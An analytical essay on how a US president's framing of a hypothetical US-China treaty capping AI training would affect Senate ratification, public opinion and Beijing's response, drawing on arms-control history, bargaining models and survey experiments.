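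Suppose the Senate would accept any AI treaty that left America at least six months ahead, and China's leaders would accept any that left them no more than eight months behind. The two governments could then agree on any American lead between six and eight months. If the president promised voters a lead of at least 12 months, no treaty could both keep that promise and be acceptable to China, even though China's position hadn't changed.

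A president might still make such a promise on purpose. He could then tell Xi that the Senate would approve only better terms. Schelling described this tactic long before Putnam did. It can work if the promise isn't so demanding that the other side gives up on a deal.

Xi also has to bargain at home. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies China's treaties, but it is very unlikely to reject one that the Party leadership wants. Xi's harder task would be to keep the support of the leadership, the armed forces and the ministries without appearing to give in to the Americans.

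### What a treaty needs, and what an understanding avoids

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president needs votes from the other party. If the treaty restricted private companies, both houses would probably also have to pass a law to enforce it.

Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the SALT I missile cap. A 1961 law requires either that approval or a treaty before the United States limits its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. A political understanding with no legal force needs no vote. Trump set up the AI dialogue and promised the incident channel without one, and he could probably agree to exchange test results the same way. He would have more trouble using an understanding to stop OpenAI from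 training a model, because he would need a law giving him that power over the company.

An understanding also avoids a Senate debate, where the president would be most tempted to promise dominance. But the next president can drop it. In 2018, Trump left Barack Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Senate had never approved as a treaty. Senate approval does not reliably prevent withdrawal either. George W. Bush left the missile defence treaty and Trump left the INF Treaty without asking the Senate.

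### Why hawks find deals easier to sell at home

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major arms control agreements that Washington has signed with Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine of them, and each of those got at least 87 votes in the Senate. Democratic presidents signed the other six. One passed unopposed, and three passed with between 71 and 83 votes. Of the remaining two, Jimmy Carter withdrew the SALT II treaty, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only 7 percent of Republicans voting for it.

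Part of this is plain partisanship. Democratic senators tend to vote for arms control whoever signs it, while Republicans are much readier to do so for a Republican. Kreps and colleagues add an explanation based on trust, which they set out in a mathematical model. Each politician judges a treaty by

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

where *m* is the share of America's resources that goes to the military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician values influence abroad compared with spending at home. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

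Imagine that America spends 15 percent and its rival 10 percent, and that a treaty would cut both by a third. The formula gives these values for a hawk and a dove, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| | Hawk (*g* = 0.9) | Dove (*g* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| Both countries keep the treaty | 1.44 | 1.14 |
| The rival breaks it | 1.35 | 1.10 |

A senator who knows little about the rival can learn something from a hawk's signature, because the hawk would sign only if he expected the rival to comply. The senator can't learn much from the signature of a dove, who wants to spend less anyway and would sign even if he expected the rival to cheat.

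A dove on AI policy is a president who would restrict American developers whatever China did. Senators could infer little from his signature on a treaty about whether Beijing would keep it. Trump has publicly refused to slow American AI down, so they could infer more from his signature, unless they thought he had signed to win a Nobel Peace Prize or to secure Chinese purchases of American crops.

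The president's words play no part in this model. A hawk's signature is informative because he would dislike a treaty that China broke. A dove can't gain the same credibility by talking about dominance, since anybody can do that. But if a president is so hawkish that he won't give up even the minimum the rival demands, there is no treaty to ratify.

Dovish presidents do get treaties ratified, but they have to make more concessions to win Senate support. Most senators look to a few colleagues who specialise in defence and know nearly as much about the rival as the president does. These specialists are often hawkish, and they can ask for something in return for an endorsement. Obama agreed to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons to get New START through the Senate, and Carter offered higher defence spending to win support for SALT II. Kreps and colleagues call these extra concessions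 the *ratification premium*. They argue that other senators can still judge a treaty by how much a hawkish specialist asked for, because he would demand much more to support one he expected the rival to break.

To ratify an AI treaty, a president would need the endorsement of someone like Senator Cotton, who might want, among other things, the location checks in his Chip Security Act in return. But tightening export controls to win his support could lead China to reject the deal. The model omits this risk because it treats the rival as passive. That was a fair simplification for Moscow, which doesn't seem to have objected to the military spending that Carter and Obama offered to win Senate votes. China, however, objects every time Washington tightens chip controls.

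Experiments on voters support the same conclusion as the Senate record. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. In one experiment (described in Mattes and Weeks 2018), a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense. His party and whether he was a hawk or a dove varied at random. Half the sample then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and the other half that he had changed nothing.

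The friendly gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dovish president and by 12 for a hawkish one, a difference of 23 points. Mattes and Weeks then told people how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, the dove more. If China reciprocated, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove still lost support. People were more confident that the policy served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they came to see him as a moderate.

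This is good evidence about reputations, but it doesn't test advantage framing. President Richards never explained his gesture by promising to keep China behind. He also acted alone, and Americans might have viewed a treaty more favorably if it bound China too. It is uncertain whether Trump would benefit from a hawk's reputation on AI. He opposes limits on American companies, but he has been open to selling China H200 chips, and members of Congress who want stricter controls may not consider him a hawk. The editors of the article by Mattes and Weeks noted that Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted in 2018 that he could rely on such a reputation in his talks with North Korea.

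Politicians can gain from sounding tougher than their voters. The political scientist Friedman (2022), not the critic of *AI 2040*, found that Americans think presidential candidates are stronger leaders if they seem likely to raise defence spending, although most voters don't want the increase. Voters are also more likely to back these candidates, even after he allows for how closely the candidates' positions match the voters' own. A candidate could promise dominance in AI for the same reason, whether or not voters wanted an unrestrained race.

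Ordinary voters may not decide whether a treaty is ratified. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported it, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. If an AI treaty attracted as little attention, a president would gain more by persuading a few specialists in the Senate than by finding a popular slogan. But AI affects people's jobs and children in a way that missile counts did not, so more people might follow the debate.

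### How an offer sounds to the rival

People often like a proposal less when they think an adversary made it, which psychologists call *reactive devaluation*. In an experiment from the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan to cut both superpowers' nuclear weapons drastically. 90 percent thought the plan was fair or favourable to the United States when it was attributed to Reagan, compared with 80 percent when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when it was attributed to Gorbachev.

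Reagan's name therefore raised the analysts' figure by ten points, and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36. Later work found the same tendency in Israel, where people rated an Israeli peace proposal lower if they thought Palestinians had written it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) treats this tendency as a barrier to settling disputes in general. The experiments changed only the name attached to a plan, so they don't measure the added effect of boasting. They do suggest that Chinese officials would be suspicious of an American cap even if nobody in Washington had talked about winning, and that Americans would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one. A proposal from scientists of both countries might meet less suspicion.

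Tough public language may convince a rival that a threat is real and may rally voters at home, but it also makes it harder for the rival's leader to compromise. *A Preference for War* used a survey experiment on a large national sample of American adults to study how a sense of fairness affects support for settlements. It concludes that leaders have less reason to accept a settlement that looks imposed on them. For Xi, signing a treaty that an American president had described as a victory could look much like accepting an imposed settlement.

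Two American survey experiments in April and May 2021 tested how a leader's reputation affects another country's response to his offer. The 4,575 participants read that Russia would close some of its Arctic bases in 2027 and said whether the United States should close some of its own. The Russian leader was a hawk in some versions and a dove in others. The United States was stronger than Russia in the Arctic in one experiment and weaker in the other.

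| America's position in the Arctic | Russia's offer | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Close 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| Stronger | Close 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Weaker | Close 1 of 9 bases | 18% | 3 points, too small to be reliable |
| Weaker | Close 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

A hawkish reputation helps leaders at home but is a handicap abroad. In both experiments, when a leader closed one base, people were 31 points more likely to believe the leader sincerely wanted peace if that leader was a dove rather than a hawk.

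But the results for the weaker country matter most for China, and in those the size of the offer affected support much more than the leader's reputation did. A large offer raised support by 26 points, while a dovish leader added only three to six. People whose country would still have been weaker after a small concession didn't want to match it, however sincere they thought the Russian leader was. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, a polite American president who offered a freeze that left China behind would do little better than a rude one, and real limits on American models would do more than a change of tone. The participants were Americans imagining a dispute over bases, so this is only a rough guide to how the Politburo would judge a compute cap.

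### What the public thinks about limits on AI

In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two AI policies. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China in technology.

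The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Of these, 64 percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The two sponsors want very different things, so it is less likely that either slanted the questions to get its result.

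Neither question was about a treaty with China. People who favour safety rules might change their minds if they heard that Chinese companies could break them, or that the treaty would let China catch up. Gallup's question also mentioned slower development, but not the possibility that the US would fall to second place. These polls are better evidence that a president could defend limits on safety grounds than that he could defend a particular deal with Xi.

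There is less evidence about the Chinese public, and it concerns foreign policy in general. Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* finds that Chinese internet users are not very sensitive to moralistic rhetoric. He advises American officials to tailor moral appeals to their audience, and suggests that warnings about economic damage or loss of reputation might work better in China. An American speech about humanity's duty to control AI could therefore appeal to Americans but have little effect on Chinese audiences. A warning that a runaway AI agent might shut down Chinese ports or banks would probably get more attention in China.

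### From a promise to distrust

Beijing follows the American debate closely, so no one can promise American voters dominance without Beijing hearing it. This first step from an American promise to Chinese distrust is easy to document. In September, Global Times had Chinese experts comment on American arguments about a slowdown, and Beall's hosts could name the American programmes that worried them.

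The later steps are inferences. A Chinese official who reads the promise may conclude that the treaty's purpose is to fulfil it. He would then expect China to get less influence under the treaty. By the calculation based on Gan's model, China would have good reason to cheat if it expected much less from the treaty than it could win by racing. The official might recommend a secret programme as insurance. If American spies found it, they would take it as evidence that China had never meant to comply.

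Chinese supporters of limits could also lose influence. Putnam observed that messages from abroad can strengthen a country's supporters of an agreement, but can also cause a backlash against them. Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists who warn about superintelligence could be helped or hurt in this way. Their argument is easier to make if the American offer echoes their warnings, but much harder if their opponents can quote an American president saying the treaty will keep China in second place.

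Promising senators that the treaty would keep America ahead would also constrain the president. If Chinese models then caught up without China breaking the treaty, his critics could call it a failure, and he would be under pressure to tighten export controls or withdraw. Beijing could foresee this and would have reason to doubt that Washington would stay in the treaty once it stopped favouring America, even if it believed every other American assurance.

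### What the 2026 summits can and cannot show

American and Chinese officials described the same 2026 AI talks differently, in ways that suited their audiences at home. Bessent credited the American lead for the talks, so Americans heard that China had joined them because it was behind. Chinese officials spoke of two leading AI powers, and the Chinese public heard that America was treating their country as an equal.

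The boasting did not prevent an agreement. Beijing confirmed the dialogue soon after Bessent's remark, and Xi accepted the incident channel the same week Trump posted about winning AI.

The three summits don't show that the language was harmless. Both governments were also bargaining over tariffs, rare earths and Taiwan, and nobody can know what Xi would have offered a more modest American president. The agreements were also so small that Beijing had little reason to refuse them. A warning system for accidents doesn't leave China behind, however much Americans boast about it. Nobody at the summits asked China to accept a cap on training, so they can't show how Beijing would respond to a cap that a president had advertised as a way to stay ahead.

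In November, Trump sounded more cooperative than Beijing. He announced "joint guardrails", while the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned none. So the two governments don't always talk tougher to their own people than to each other. Trump may have wanted to come home with an achievement, and Beijing may have preferred not to confirm an unwritten commitment.

### The case that tough talk costs little

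Some people would say that concern about how talk of American dominance affects negotiations is excessive, because professional diplomats know that politicians boast. Nearly every American politician says that the United States must lead in AI, so Beijing learns almost nothing when one more says it. The Soviet government ratified the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 even though Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had just boasted of American superiority to the Senate.

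Research on Washington gives this view some support. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews and a survey experiment with nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals. They found more variety of opinion about China than outsiders might expect, but many participants saw some "hawkflation", or pressure to sound tougher, and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. Chinese analysts should therefore assume that some American officials are more flexible than they sound.

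Tough words may also be easier to take back than politicians fear. In an American survey experiment on a crisis with North Korea, a president made a vague threat that failed to prevent a chemical attack. The results gave little evidence that his wording had forced him to carry it out.

The best argument for tough talk is that it might get the treaty ratified. A president who spoke only of equality might please Beijing but lose in the Senate, and a treaty that America never ratifies is worth little to China. Chinese leaders might sensibly put up with some boasting if it helps the treaty win 67 votes in the Senate.

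This argument is persuasive about boasts that have nothing to do with the treaty's terms. If a president says that American engineers are the best in the world and then signs an equal cap, Chinese officials can read the text and ignore the speech. Soviet leaders could do that in 1963 because the test ban applied the same rules to everybody. But if a freeze really would lock in America's lead, Chinese officials would be foolish to ignore a president who said so, because the speech would accurately describe the treaty.

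Beijing also finds it harder to discount Washington's words when its actions match them. When Washington tightened the chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese officials who had dismissed talk of dominance as campaign rhetoric had a reason to take it more seriously.

### Three ways to present the same cap

Suppose the treaty set the same cap on AI training for both countries, with inspections. A president could present the cap in at least three ways, saying that it would keep America ahead, that it would protect both countries from AI neither could control, or that neither country could go further than the other. The table compares the likely effects of each.

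| Presentation | Senate | American public | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | May reassure hawks, but sets a standard the treaty could fail. Inferred | Tough positions make candidates look strong. Tested on defence spending, not AI | Makes the cap look like containment. Inferred; experiments on imposed settlements used Americans |
| Shared danger | Depends on whether trusted specialists confirm the danger and the checks. Inferred from the ratification model | Large majorities favour safety rules. Polled, but not for a treaty with China | Close to Xi's own language about human control. Inferred |
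| Equal restraint | Meets the old demand for equal limits, but lets China catch up. Inferred from past treaties | Unknown | Fits China's demand for reciprocity. Inferred |

Better wording can't fix the problem with promising that a treaty would preserve American dominance. The promise would be true only if the treaty froze the two countries at unequal levels, which China would probably refuse. Under a common ceiling it would be false, and an alert senator would point that out.

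Shared danger is probably the best reason to give for a cap, because it is the only one of the three that a president could give in both Washington and Beijing without alarming either. But a senator can believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still think that China will cheat, so the president would also have to show how inspectors would catch cheating. Chinese officials may suspect that the danger is an excuse, as their Foreign Ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" suggests.

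Beijing is most likely to accept terms of equal restraint, but a treaty described that way would be the hardest for an American president to defend. He would have to admit that the country was giving up the chance to go further. His critics would answer that America would give up more under an equal ceiling because it was ahead. He could reply that American companies would still be free to compete below the ceiling, in chips, products and services. That would be true, and it would let him talk about American strength without claiming that the treaty was meant to preserve it.

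Reagan did something similar. He had a reputation as a hawk and had built up the military, but in January 1984 he told Congress that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He and Gorbachev repeated the sentence in their joint statement at Geneva the following year. Reagan could convince Americans that he was tough without promising that Moscow would lose from an agreement, and Gorbachev could endorse the same words.
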